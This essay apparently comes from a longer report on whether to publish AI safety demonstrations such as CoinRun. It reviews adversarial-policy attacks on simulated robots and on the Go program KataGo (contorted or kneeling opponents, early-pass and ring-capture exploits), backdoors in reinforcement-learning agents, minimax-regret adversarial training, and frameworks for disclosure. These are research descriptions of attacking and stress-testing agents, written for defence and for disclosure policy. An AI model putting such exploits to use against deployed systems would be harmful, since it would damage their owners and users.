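No data appear to directly address the worry that an example may be too slight for its subject. Field found no significant fall in concern after any of the four readings, but none of them was comical or small in scale. The two experts who lowered their estimates at Harvard are too few to count as a backlash, and they had seen no demonstration. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* reports three survey experiments, with 10,800 participants in total, on a different unwanted effect. They tested whether talk of extinction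 draws attention away from present harms such as biased systems, and found that it does not.

A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could give one group a written account of CoinRun and another the same account with paired clips from training and testing, then ask both groups how likely such failures are in useful systems and, separately, how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. If the clips trivialise the concern, the group that saw them should rate catastrophe as less likely, even if it rates failures in useful systems as more likely. By the rule of thumb above, detecting a difference of half a standard deviation would require 64 people per group, slightly more in total than Field recruited.

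Finding out whether the clips change what people work on would be much harder. Suppose 10% of the researchers who read only the description later start some safety research, and 15% of those who also see the clips do. Detecting that difference would take about 700 people in each group. At a response rate of 10%, the organisers would have to invite about 14,000 researchers, most of the number AI Impacts invited to its latest survey. They would also have to contact the participants again months later.

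## Experiments in which an adversary chooses the environment

A demonstration of misaligned goals might help someone who wants an agent to fail, even if it persuades nobody. Koch and colleagues raised this danger at the end of their impact statement. By 2021, other researchers had been attacking trained agents for several years, so those earlier experiments show what an attacker could already do. More recently, researchers have let an adversary choose an agent's training levels, hoping that the agent would then learn the intended goal.

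### Attack, tampering and accident

A prankster who knows the habits of the dog in the earlier example could move its bed just before ringing the doorbell. A neighbour could have interfered earlier by giving the dog biscuits while the owner was training it. The owner could also move the bed while redecorating, without considering the dog.

The adversary in the 2021 statement resembles the prankster, who doesn't influence the training and only chooses a situation for the trained agent. An attacker who can influence the training doesn't need a proxy goal that arose by chance, because they can plant a backdoor. *TooBadRL* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes such backdoors, which leave the agent working normally until a chosen pattern appears in its observations.

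Gleave (2020), in *Physically realistic attacks on deep reinforcement learning*, wanted agents to withstand both malicious attacks and natural shifts, which happen without an attacker. He recalled that failures in automated trading had cost Knight Capital $460 million. Publishing a demonstration doesn't cause accidental shifts and might help someone prevent them, so the harm that Koch and colleagues had in mind depends on deliberate attacks against finished agents.

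### Opponents that win by falling over

In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues attacked simulated humanoid robots that another team had trained for two-player games. In one game, a runner tries to reach a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. The others included a penalty shoot-out and a form of sumo wrestling. The robots had trained by self-play against older versions of their opponents for 680 million to 1,360 million time steps, which ought to make them hard to beat.

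Earlier attacks, some from 2017, altered the image an agent received. Gleave and colleagues thought an attacker would rarely have that kind of access. For example, a pedestrian can step in front of a self-driving car but cannot edit its camera image. The researchers therefore let the attacker control only the opposing robot.

The victim's policy stayed fixed, so from the attacker's side the victim was simply part of the environment. Suppose the attacker takes action a in state s, the victim responds with action v, and T gives the probabilities of the next state. The attacker then faces an environment with the rule

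T_attack(s, a) = T(s, a, v), where v comes from the victim's policy in state s.

Finding an attack is now an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with a reward for winning. The attacker needs many practice games against the victim but doesn't need to see inside its network. Training each attacking policy took 20 million steps, less than 3% as many as the victims had trained for, and about eight hours on four processor cores.

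In the running game, the best attacking policy stayed on the ground in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without being touched. To find out why, the researchers made a blind version of the runner by replacing its observations of the opponent's position with a fixed, typical value. The table gives the share of games the opponent won.

| Opponent | Against the normal runner | Against the blind runner |
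|---|---|---|
| Ordinary blocker | 47% | 78% |
| Attacking policy | 86% | at most 1% |

Blinding the runner made it perform worse against an ordinary blocker but almost completely protected it from the attacking policy. The attack therefore depended on what the runner saw.

Opponents that moved at random or lay limp each beat the runner less than 1% of the time, so unfamiliarity alone did not produce this effect. The attacker had to search for the particular unfamiliar observations that disrupted the runner's behavior. In sumo, where a player loses by falling, the attacking policy learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over trying to tackle it in 88% of games, but against two others the kneeling policy won only 62% and 45% of games, less often than ordinary opponents did. The attack was also much weaker against four-legged robots, which observed fewer joints on their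 opponents' bodies.

Both failures are capability failures in the terms of the 2021 paper, because neither victim pursued a wrong goal. The runner fell over rather than running competently to some other place, and the sumo wrestler was still trying to knock its opponent down. The blind runner's success shows that the runner still had the skill, but it didn't apply that skill to anything while it could see its attacker.

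The same is true of a smaller experiment in *Observed Adversaries in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). A robot had to carry two boxes to a cart while a simulated human moved on the other side of a road that neither could cross. The human could influence the robot only by being seen. In one episode, the human learned to loiter near a corner, and the robot stopped moving.

Gleave and colleagues also tried to repair the runner by training it further against the attacking policy, whose win rate fell from 87% to about 10%. A runner trained only against the attacker forgot how to play against an ordinary blocker, so the researchers mixed in ordinary games. The ordinary blocker then won 57% of the time, up from 48% before the repair. When the researchers repeated the attack on the repaired runners, they found new policies that won at least as often as the original had, but by lying where the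 runner would trip over them. Gleave took this as a sign that the repaired runner was meaningfully more robust, because it no longer fell just from seeing its opponent.

### Attacks on superhuman Go programs

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked a much stronger agent, KataGo, which was then the strongest Go program available to the public. They chose it because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit. In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones to surround territory, and a player captures a group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo's neural network suggests moves and estimates its chance of winning. KataGo can also search through possible continuations before it moves, and more search makes it stronger.

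The researchers adapted the 2019 attack and let the attacking program query a copy of KataGo's network while planning its moves. Their first attack got KataGo to pass too early. The game ends when both players pass, and the attacker then had more points under the computer rules KataGo used. The attack won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, and training the attacker took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

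The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing until passing could no longer affect the result. The original attacker lost all 1,000 games against this version. The researchers trained a new attacker against it, using about 14% of the compute used to train KataGo, and found a second weakness. The new attacker led KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the ring.

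KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of the program's training games from positions in which such an attack was under way. By May 2023 the existing attacker won none of 50 games against a KataGo that searched only lightly. Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further, and it began winning again. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that a new version of the ring attack still worked after the developers added more attack positions to the training in February 2024.

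| KataGo version | Positions searched per move | Attack | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | No search | Early pass | 99.9% |
| 2022, with the rule on passing | No search | Early pass | 0% |
| 2022, with the rule on passing | No search | Ring | 100% |
| 2022, with the rule on passing | 4,096 | Ring | 95.7% |
| 2022 | 10 million | Ring | 72% |
| May 2023, after training on ring positions | 4,096 | Ring, retrained | 47% |
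| May 2023, after training on ring positions | 100,000 | Ring, retrained | 17.5% |
| May 2024, after further such training | 65,536 | Ring, new version | 56% |

The 72% and 17.5% rates are imprecise because they come from only 50 and 40 games, respectively. The rise to 56% does not mean that KataGo had become easier to beat, because the 2023 and 2024 attackers faced different networks with different amounts of search. But search alone did not solve the problem. KataGo still lost most games when it searched 10 million positions per move, which took more than an hour each time on good home hardware.

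The attackers were poor players and lost to human amateurs. They still beat KataGo, which had beaten professionals, so they must have been exploiting a specific weakness in KataGo.

In the ring attack, KataGo's estimated chance of winning stayed above 99% for most of a losing game and often collapsed only one move before the capture. Wang and colleagues compared two positions that differed by a single stone, one with a complete ring and one without. The network processed them similarly until its 26th layer, where a few channels responded very differently. Training on ring positions changed those same channels. These results fit another capability failure, in which the program was playing to win but misjudged a shape on the board.

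The early pass looks more like evidence of a wrong goal. Human players usually agree to remove stones that cannot survive, and by that convention KataGo would often have been ahead when it passed. One could therefore describe it as playing to win by human scoring instead of the computer rules. A test of that description would need to check whether KataGo also passed against ordinary opponents whenever the two ways of scoring gave different winners. Without such a test, a simple mistake about when to pass explains the losses equally well.

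### What the 2021 paper could add to these attacks

Gleave and colleagues posted their paper in May 2019 and released their code and videos. Koch and colleagues cited it in their own paper, posted two years later. So an attacker who wanted to defeat a trained agent in 2021 already had a working method that searched for weaknesses automatically. The attacker didn't need the idea of a proxy goal, because the search might well have discovered that moving the coin was enough, given control over where the coin went and enough practice against an agent like the one in CoinRun.

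Practice games are difficult or impossible to arrange when access to the victim is limited, but someone who understands the failure may not need them. After studying the attacker's games, a Go expert on Wang's team learned the ring attack and used it without help from a computer. He won more than 90% of his online games against a highly ranked KataGo bot that the researchers had not set up. He won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an enormous advantage. Other people then used ring attacks against several more Go programs.

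The attacking program did much worse against other Go programs, winning 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo without further training. The human could adapt the idea to a new opponent, whereas the program still predicted moves as if it were playing KataGo. This is the best evidence in these experiments for the 2021 worry. It shows that a clear account of a failure can be easier to apply to new systems than the software that found it, and a CoinRun clip is even easier to understand than a game of Go.

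But the Go players learned a weakness in programs that people were using, whereas the 2021 paper described weaknesses in agents that existed only for research. An attacker could not use the paper to find out which proxy a working system had learned.

Publishing the Go attacks also directly helped KataGo's developers defend against them. KataGo had been public since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues knew, nobody had exploited these weaknesses before. The team gave game records to KataGo's main developer, David Wu, who used positions from them in training. The resulting defence was incomplete, but the developers could not have chosen those positions without knowing about the attack.

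None of these attackers set out to exploit a proxy goal, so the experiments cannot show whether anyone has knowingly used goal misgeneralization against a deployed system. An ordinary incident report might not show this either, because its writers would have to establish what goal the agent had learned, that the attacker knew or guessed that goal, and that the agent had not simply become confused.

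### Levels that separate the proxy from the intended goal

KataGo's developers added the dangerous positions by hand after someone had shown them the attack. An adversary could supply such positions during training, before the agent meets a hostile opponent. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues studied this idea for goal misgeneralization in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. Their adversary chooses levels, which are specific layouts of an environment, such as a maze with set positions for the walls, cheese and starting point.

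They first define two types of level. As before, R is the intended reward rule and R′ the proxy rule, and J(π, R, θ) is policy π's average total reward under R, now in a single level θ. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal under R′ is also optimal under R, so training there can never penalize pursuing the proxy. A level is distinguishing, by a margin C, if some policy that is optimal under R′ falls more than C short of the best possible reward under R.

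In a maze where the intended goal is the cheese and the proxy is the top left corner, a level with cheese in the corner is non-distinguishing. A level with cheese elsewhere usually distinguishes the two goals, because a mouse can walk to the corner and stay there without getting the cheese. But if walls make the cheese impossible to reach, every policy gets no reward, so the mouse can't learn from the level which goal to follow.

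In a proxy-distinguishing distribution shift, distinguishing levels make up a share α of the training levels and a larger share β of the levels the agent meets after training. The risk is greatest when α is close to 0 and β is close to 1. In CoinRun, α was 0 when every training level had its coin at the end.

Ordinary training optimizes average reward, but in practice it stops near the best average. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1 and training may stop at any policy within ε of the best. A policy that pursues the proxy perfectly loses nothing on non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on each distinguishing level, so its average loss in training is at most α. Training may stop at this policy if α is no larger than ε. Later, the policy may lose more than C on each distinguishing level, so its average loss can exceed β × C.

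This result, the researchers' first theorem, shows that ordinary training can end in goal misgeneralization under these conditions, but not that it will. A learner with a strong tendency towards the intended goal might still learn it.

To illustrate the danger with invented numbers, suppose a coin is worth 10 points, and an agent that always runs right collects every coin in the usual place but only 30% of misplaced coins. On a level with a misplaced coin, this agent averages 3 points while a perfect agent scores 10, so the first agent's regret is 10 − 3 = 7. If 2% of training levels have misplaced coins, its average loss is 0.02 × 7 = 0.14 points per episode.

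| Share of levels with a misplaced coin | Average reward of the agent that runs right | Average loss compared with a perfect agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 0 |
| 2% | 9.86 | 0.14 |
| 50% | 6.5 | 3.5 |
| 100% | 3 | 7 |

Suppose training can stop at any agent whose average score is within 0.2 points of the best. If coins are misplaced in 2% of levels, the agent that runs to the right loses 0.14 points on average, which is within that margin. If an adversary always picks levels with misplaced coins, the same agent loses 7 points on average, which is far outside it. The agent behaves the same way on each level as before, but its mistake counts for more in training.

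### What minimax regret guarantees

An adversary that simply tried to make the agent lose would be a bad teacher. It could choose mazes with cheese behind solid walls, where nobody can earn anything. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried training of this kind, their agents failed to become competent in any levels. Regret avoids the problem because it is the gap between the agent's reward and the best possible reward in the same level:

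G(π, θ) = max over π* of J(π*, R, θ) − J(π, R, θ).

An agent has zero regret on an impossible maze and on an easy maze it already solves. The adversary gains most from levels where the current policy fails but a better one would succeed. The training objective, called minimax regret, is to find a policy whose regret is small even when the adversary chooses the worst possible levels.

The second theorem gives a guarantee for agents that can see everything relevant about a level. A single ideal policy could then do the best thing in every level, so the smallest achievable worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of that minimum has an average regret of at most ε under any mix of the allowed levels. The levels the agent meets later are one such mix, so its reward there is within ε of the best possible. Conversely, a policy that stays within ε of the best possible reward under every mix must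 have nearly minimal worst-case regret.

The designer doesn't need to know the proxy in advance, or which levels separate it from the intended goal. This partly answers Hubinger's worry about untested proxies in rich environments, because the guarantee covers them all at once. But it depends on several assumptions:

- The adversary can produce the kinds of level that the agent will meet later. A situation outside that set gets no protection.
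- The reward is correct in unusual levels as well as ordinary ones. In a maze it is easy to reward the mouse for reaching the cheese wherever it is. A designer may have no equally reliable signal for a household robot in a strange situation.
- Training actually comes close to the smallest worst-case regret. The theorem describes policies that have this property, without providing a method sure to find one.
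- The agent can observe which level it is in. If it cannot, some regret may be impossible to remove and the guarantee becomes weaker.

*Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) shows how much harm that last condition can do. In its example, two mazes look identical to the agent but require different choices at a junction. The reward is 1 for a correct choice and -1 for a wrong one, so an agent that can only guess averages 0, a regret of 1 compared with an agent that knows the answer. Other mazes are solvable and give a reward of 0.9, so regret there cannot exceed 0.9. An adversary that always maximizes regret will keep choosing the two ambiguous mazes, where the agent has nothing left to learn, and may never show it the solvable ones.

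Beukman and colleagues call this regret stagnation. To address it, they fix the agent's behaviour on the hardest levels, remove those levels from the adversary's choices, and repeat the game on the remaining levels. The agent can then improve on the other levels without losing its worst-case protection. They prove that each round never worsens the worst-case regret on the remaining levels, but repeating the procedure until it has covered every level is impractical in a large environment.

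### How well the adversary worked as a trainer

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested minimax regret in three small mazes modelled on those of 2021. The proxy for the cheese was the top left corner in one maze and a dish that usually held the cheese in another. The third was a version of keys and chests, with 3 keys and 10 chests in ordinary levels and 10 keys and 3 chests in distinguishing ones. They varied the share of distinguishing levels available for training from one in 100,000 to one in ten, and also tried none.

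The experiments compared ordinary training on random levels with two methods that use an adversary. Prioritised level replay, or PLR, samples levels at random, stores those with the highest estimated regret and trains the agent on them. ACCEL also makes small changes to the stored levels, such as adding a wall or moving the mouse's starting point, and keeps the altered versions if their regret is high. In the main experiments, these changes could not turn a non-distinguishing level into a distinguishing one, so ACCEL could only make more distinguishing levels by altering ones it had already found.

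Both methods need an estimate of regret. A practical version takes the best score reached on a level during training and subtracts the agent's current average score on that level. For comparison, the researchers also calculated the highest achievable score exactly, which is possible in a small maze but would rarely be possible elsewhere.

Ordinary training produced goal misgeneralization in the corner maze and in keys and chests until about 10% of levels were distinguishing. In the dish maze, 1% was enough to prevent it. In the corner maze, every method with an adversary prevented it at 1%, and some did so at lower shares. ACCEL with exact regret did best, preventing it in all three environments at every share above zero that the team tested.

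The researchers checked that the failures were goal misgeneralization. The failing agents performed well on ordinary levels. On levels that separated the intended goal from the learned one, the mice still reached the corner or the dish, and the agents in keys and chests carried more keys than they could use. These failures therefore differ from those of the robots that fell over and of KataGo, which lost its ring of stones.

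The 10% threshold looks high compared with CoinRun, where placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels made a large difference. Abdel Sadek and colleagues say this prevented the failure, although adamShimi read the original chart as showing that some of it remained. Either way, the share needed evidently depends on the environment, so a designer cannot assume that 2% is enough.

The adversary sometimes failed. When distinguishing levels were very rare, PLR might not find enough of them, and with practical estimates of regret it was the least robust of the methods that used an adversary. In keys and chests, ACCEL with practical estimates did worse than ordinary training, probably because high scores were hard to reach by luck in levels with few chests. If no agent had ever done well on such a level, its best recorded score was low, so the agent's estimated regret was also low and the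 adversary chose other levels. ACCEL then made the problem worse by multiplying those other levels.

When there were no distinguishing levels, the main version of ACCEL had none to multiply. Another version, which could move the cheese anywhere or change the numbers of keys and chests, prevented goal misgeneralization even then. But somebody had to allow the program to move the cheese, and a designer who never thinks of varying an object's position might leave that option out. The adversary could not then expose the problem.

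In one maze, with the cheese placed in 122 different positions, some successfully trained agents did well almost everywhere but failed when the cheese was in a few particular squares. An adversary who chose where to put the cheese could look for those squares.

The extra protection also took more computing. In the corner and dish mazes, an ordinary training run took about 40 minutes on one graphics processor, and a run with an adversary took about 80. This is practical for mazes, but searching for high-regret situations could be much more demanding where a single trial takes hours or where no accurate simulator exists.

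The 2025 paper also has a broader-impact statement, which warns that making agents more capable in unfamiliar situations without correcting their goals could make outcomes worse, because the agents would pursue the wrong goals more skillfully. It suggests that more capable systems should make better adversaries for training. The statement does not mention deliberate misuse, although an attacker could also use a program that finds levels where an agent has high regret.

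To use such a search against an agent, an attacker would need a copy of the agent or many chances to test it, a simulator, and enough control over the real environment to recreate what the search found. The owner normally already has the agent and the simulator, and can retrain the agent on the results. In 2020, Gleave recommended that owners of safety-critical agents attack them for this purpose. Dennis and colleagues published the regret-seeking adversary the same year, so an attacker could have started using this kind of search before the CoinRun experiment appeared.

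## Theories of when disclosure helps defenders more than attackers

Publishing the attacks on Go programs helped both KataGo's developers, who trained their program on positions from the attacks, and other players, who used the same trick against several more programs. Theories of disclosure are meant to predict, before publication, whether defenders or attackers will gain more.

### How true information can cause harm

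*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) supplied much of the vocabulary for this debate. It defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or potential spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The paper catalogues these risks without estimating how common or serious they are, or comparing them with the benefits of knowledge. Authors can therefore use it to notice a danger, but not to decide whether to publish.

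Specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, can be hazardous because a reader can use it directly. A general idea can also be hazardous if a capable reader can work out the details, and just showing that something is possible may encourage others to attempt it. Drawing attention to information that is already public can make it more dangerous, because an adversary must search through many ways to do harm, and public discussion of the worst weaknesses shortens that search. A vivid account may also provoke a reaction that a dry account of the same event would not.

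The CoinRun release included each kind of information. The code and trained networks were specific data, though harmless in themselves. The general idea had been public since Hubinger's 2019 list, so the 2021 paper mainly added a vivid example, proof that the idea worked, and more attention. Its impact statement drew slightly more attention to the danger by suggesting that an adversary could deliberately cause such a shift.

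Publishing a demonstration can be hazardous because it proves that a failure is possible, draws attention to it and makes it vivid. Koch and colleagues hoped to do good in these same ways, so an author can't remove the hazards without losing much of the reason to publish. Specific data, such as the trained network, is easier to leave out, because a video clip can persuade people who never download the network.

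Withholding research has risks too. Bostrom warned that clumsy attempts at suppression often backfire, because an adversary may conclude that a concealed idea is valuable. His example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. He also noted that able researchers may avoid a subject that attracts cranks, for fear of looking like cranks themselves. Publishing an experiment that anyone can repeat may make such a subject more respectable.

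### What decides who gains

In 2019 OpenAI delayed releasing the larger versions of GPT-2, a text-generating model, because it feared misuse. It called the delay an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security. Critics of the delay drew on the same field to argue for openness, saying that attackers would build their own models anyway and that defenders needed to study the threat. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) asked whether the comparison with computer security was sound.

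"The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge" (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) considers only whether publishing research increases or reduces its misuse. It leaves out the other benefits of publishing, such as scientific progress and economic growth, so research may be worth publishing even if doing so increases misuse.

In Shevlane and Dafoe's account, attackers gain little from a publication if they would have made the discovery themselves or learned it from each other. They also gain little if they never read the research or lack the money and skills to apply it. The people who gain most can apply the knowledge but could not have discovered it, a range of ability Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone".

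Defenders' gains depend on the same things, and also on how many people will look for a solution, whether a good one exists, and how hard it is to get everyone to adopt it. For example, if two rival countries both receive a centrifuge blueprint that helps them make nuclear bombs, each becomes better able to destroy the other's cities but no better able to protect its own.

Researchers often say that their paper can do no harm because another group will soon publish the same result. Shevlane and Dafoe reject this argument because every group could use it to excuse itself. They want researchers to ask what decision they would like the whole field to make. For the CoinRun experiment, the prospect of another group publishing probably doesn't change whether the benefits of publication outweigh the harms. If another team would have published it a year later, both shrink to roughly the effect of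 having the result a year earlier.

### Testing the comparison with software

In coordinated vulnerability disclosure, someone who finds a flaw in a program first reports it privately to its maintainer. The maintainer checks the report and writes a patch, a change to the code that removes the flaw. The finder and maintainer agree on a publication date, and the finder often sets a deadline so that the maintainer can't delay forever. The maintainer then releases the patch, and one or both of them describe the flaw publicly. The delay gives defenders a head start. Users learn from the description why they should update, and other programmers learn to avoid the same mistake.

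Disclosing a software flaw works well because a patch often takes only weeks to write, removes the flaw completely and reaches many users automatically. Attackers also have a good chance of finding the flaw themselves, so secrecy would not protect users for long.

In 2003 a computer security researcher applied the same practice to locks, publishing a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. Owners had no simple, fully effective remedy except to give up master keys, which would have meant changing locks by hand all over the world. Locksmiths called him irresponsible.

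Shevlane and Dafoe thought that much misuse of AI would be even harder to fix, because it exploits social habits. In one case, criminals used synthetic speech to imitate a chief executive on the phone. The fraud worked because people recognise each other by voice, a habit nobody can patch. They tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would make misuse worse on balance in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security.

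Their warning applies less directly to CoinRun. In the telephone fraud, AI was the criminals' tool, and the people they deceived had to defend themselves. With goal misgeneralization, the AI agent itself fails, so its developer can repair it through training. Shevlane and Dafoe similarly argue, in an appendix on unintended harm, that when the danger comes from a defect in the technology, researchers can fix the technology before or after publication.

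A training method still differs from a program with one maintainer. The table compares an ordinary software flaw, a wrong goal in one company's delivery robot, and the general tendency, demonstrated in a small game, to learn wrong goals.

| | Flaw in a program | Wrong goal in one company's robot | Tendency shown in a small game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could receive a private warning | The maintainer | The manufacturer | No one in particular, since many developers use similar training |
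| Repair | A patch, often within weeks | Retraining in more varied situations | More varied training, if the developer knows what to vary |
| How the repair spreads | Often by automatic update | The manufacturer updates its robots | Each developer must look for wrong goals in their own agents |
| What an attacker learns | A way to attack that program | A way to attack that robot | A general idea |

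Coordinated disclosure suits the robot because the finder can tell the manufacturer which object it follows by mistake and wait until the engineers have retrained it. For the CoinRun game, nobody could say when the waiting period should end. The first attempt at a repair appeared only in 2023, and keeping the result secret until then would have hidden it from the people who were going to look for a repair.

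### A condition for publishing

These considerations suggest a simple rule. An author should publish if the expected harm that defenders prevent because of what they newly learn is greater than the expected harm that attackers cause because of what they newly learn. In symbols:

p × r × L > a × s × M

For defenders, p is the probability that developers learn something useful that they would not otherwise have learned in time, L is the expected harm from the failure without publication, and r is the share of that harm they could then prevent. For attackers, a is the probability that an attacker learns something new, s is the probability that this makes an attack succeed that would otherwise have failed, and M is the harm from that attack.

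Suppose a team is deciding whether to publish a game demonstration that might be relevant to delivery robots. All the numbers here are invented. Without publication, the team expects accidents caused by wrong goals to do £10 million of damage over the next few years. There is a 20% chance that developers will learn something new from the paper, and if they do, they will prevent 10% of the damage. The expected saving is

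0.20 × 0.10 × £10 million = £200,000.

The team also sees a 5% chance that an attacker will learn something new from the paper. The attacker would then have a 2% chance of carrying out an attack that causes £20 million of damage. The expected loss is

0.05 × 0.02 × £20 million = £20,000.

The saving is ten times the loss, so the rule favours publication. Each row of the next table shows how much one number would have to change, with the others held fixed, for the saving to equal the loss.

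| Input | Team's estimate | Value at which the sides are equal |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that developers learn something new (p) | 20% | 2% |
| Share of damage they then prevent (r) | 10% | 1% |
| Damage expected from accidents (L) | £10 million | £1 million |
| Chance that an attacker learns something new (a) | 5% | 50% |
| Chance that the attacker then succeeds (s) | 2% | 20% |
| Damage from a successful attack (M) | £20 million | £200 million |

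A tenfold error in any one estimate would be enough to remove the case for publishing, though it is more plausible for some estimates than others. The attacker's chance of success could easily rise that much if the paper were more specific. If naming a particular robot and the object it wrongly follows raised this chance from 2% to 40%, the expected loss would be £400,000, twice the expected saving, and the team should not publish yet. If the manufacturer retrained its robots before publication and this cut the chance back to 2%, the rule would favour publishing again.

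The defenders' side is also zero if developers can do nothing with what they learn (r = 0). Even a very small risk of attack is then a reason to keep the result private. The rule still omits any benefit unrelated to misuse or accidents.

The rule becomes much less useful when a team counts the prevention of a catastrophe, the benefit that mattered most to Koch and colleagues. If the team values preventing a catastrophe at £1 trillion and believes that its paper reduces the chance of one by one in a million, it should add £1 million to the benefits, five times the saving from accidents. Nobody can check the one-in-a-million estimate, and someone who fears that the paper will help cause a catastrophe could add an equally large and uncheckable number to the costs.

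### Estimates for small games

Nobody has measured these quantities for the 2021 demonstrations, but some evidence bears on each of them.

An attacker who can retrain a Procgen agent could probably have run the CoinRun experiment from Hubinger's description. Someone without that skill would have trouble using the code against a real machine. So there were probably few attackers who could use the code but couldn't have written it themselves. The idea is easier to use than the code, as the Go expert's wins showed. A person standing near a robot might need only the idea of moving a familiar object.

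Many more developers stood to benefit. They knew how to vary their training, but many had probably never considered the problem, since most of the researchers Gates interviewed had not heard of AI alignment. People looking for weaknesses have a reason to search the literature, but developers who have not thought about the danger need someone to point it out. This is a reason to expect p to be larger than a, provided the demonstration reaches developers.

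The results transfer poorly. Even between small mazes, agents differed in whether they favoured colour or shape, so an attacker cannot use such a result to predict what a warehouse robot will follow. The robot's developer also does not learn from it which situations to add to training. Both sides learn mainly to look for two features that always occurred together in training. The developer, who has the agent and its training data, can act on this more easily than an attacker.

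The prospects for repair are mixed. Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether a weakness is fundamental to a system or whether a fairly superficial change could remove it. In CoinRun, moving the coin in a small share of levels removed much of the failure. But the goal can be ambiguous wherever training leaves two explanations of the reward, and no known method finds every such case in a complicated system. So r is small but greater than zero.

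These considerations favour publication because attackers would gain very little from it, though defenders may gain little too. The balance would change if a demonstration identified a wrong goal in a system people use, because an attacker would then need much less skill and luck.

### The case for keeping research private

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that had worked on alignment for years, made the most thorough attempt at restraint in AI safety, though in response to a different danger. It feared that good ideas about making AI safe would also help others make it more powerful. Its *2018 Update* (2018) announced that most of its results would stay internal unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific benefit to safety.

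MIRI illustrated the problem with two pieces of mathematics. Interval arithmetic tracks the rounding errors in a calculation, which makes results more trustworthy without making computers faster, so a similar insight would be safe to publish widely. Probability theory can't identify a cat in a photograph, but it was central to how people discovered machine learning. MIRI thought its researchers could not reliably tell in advance which of the two a new insight would resemble, and that caution might require very long delays in publishing.

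MIRI also argued that secrecy would improve the research. Staff reported thinking more freely and widely at closed retreats because they didn't have to consider where each idea might lead if it became public. They could discuss an idea with colleagues first, then work out whether it was dangerous before sharing it further. MIRI added that half-formed thoughts took time to explain and were of little use to outsiders. It acknowledged a real drawback, which was that the policy would make it harder to work with researchers elsewhere who cared about the same problems.

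Two years later, MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) reported that a private project had "largely failed". It was the project that Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, had been most excited about, and he didn't know whether it failed because the team had carried it out badly, the subject was too difficult or the underlying theory was flawed. Most of MIRI's other research was also private by default, although it had published some, including new mathematical frameworks for thinking about agents.

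The failure illustrates a drawback of secrecy, because outsiders who could not examine the private work could neither point out a flaw in the theory nor learn from the attempt. But the outcome doesn't show that secrecy caused the failure. Ambitious research often fails in public too, and MIRI had no open version of the same project for comparison.

MIRI's reasons apply only weakly to the 2021 demonstrations. In 2018, MIRI said it was not trying to influence the wider field. But jbkjr and Langosco hoped to convince that field that a problem existed, and they could not have done that in private. The CoinRun demonstration also showed how an existing training method could fail, so it gave other researchers no new way to build a more capable agent.

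*MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* ranked policy and public communication above research because the institute's leaders doubted that alignment research would succeed in time. By December of that year, MIRI (2024) described informing policymakers and the public as its new focus. One dissenter argued in a note to the update that scientific advisers, regulators and decision-makers at AI laboratories needed stronger technical arguments, ideally based on experiments, more than the public needed philosophical ones. Demonstrations could supply such arguments, but only if those audiences thought the experiments were relevant.

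### The 2023 debate about interpretability

Researchers had a similar argument in 2023 about interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained networks. *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, a post on LessWrong, gave a concrete example. A paper from December 2022 had proposed H3, a new design for language models, and credited earlier interpretability work by Anthropic as an inspiration. The computing needed to process a text of length n grows with n² in the usual design and with n log n in H3, so H3 needs less computing for long texts.

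One commenter thought that this kind of influence made the field harmful overall. The commenter argued that anyone can use an insight into networks to make them safer or more capable, but that people working on capability will get more use out of most insights because they are more numerous and their task is easier. The commenter recommended studying narrower questions, such as how a model's values work, and reporting only the results that bear on them.

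Another participant objected that if capability researchers already have many ways to make progress, one more may help them very little, while safety researchers who have none may benefit greatly from a single workable method. This objection applies to disclosure in general, because what matters is how much a result adds for each group, which depends only partly on the group's size.

Participants also disagreed about whether interpretability research has advanced AI capabilities. One said that, as far as they knew, none of the gains credited to it had produced a real and lasting advance, but cautioned that so few proposed improvements last that each case provides little evidence, and that one success could have a very large effect. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, an essay on a Stanford website, defines interpretability more broadly and says that the study of attention,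 a central mechanism in language models, has led to many fundamental improvements. The essay presents this as evidence that the research is useful, but for someone worried about faster progress in AI, it is a reason for caution.

Those who favoured openness mainly wanted the field to grow. One of them argued that barriers to publishing would be toxic to a thriving academic community, and that building such a community mattered more than some gains in capability. This person also thought newcomers worried far too much, since their first project was unlikely to have much effect either way. Secrecy also harms newcomers most, because they are the least likely to receive private drafts. The student who rebuilt DeepMind's tree environment, for example, depended on published papers and code.

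Open publication remained common. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) surveys unsolved questions and has contributors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, several nonprofits and universities. Its first author, Lee Sharkey, was also one of the five researchers behind the 2021 demonstrations. The survey shows that prominent researchers still thought it worthwhile to publish their research agenda, though they may have kept individual results private.

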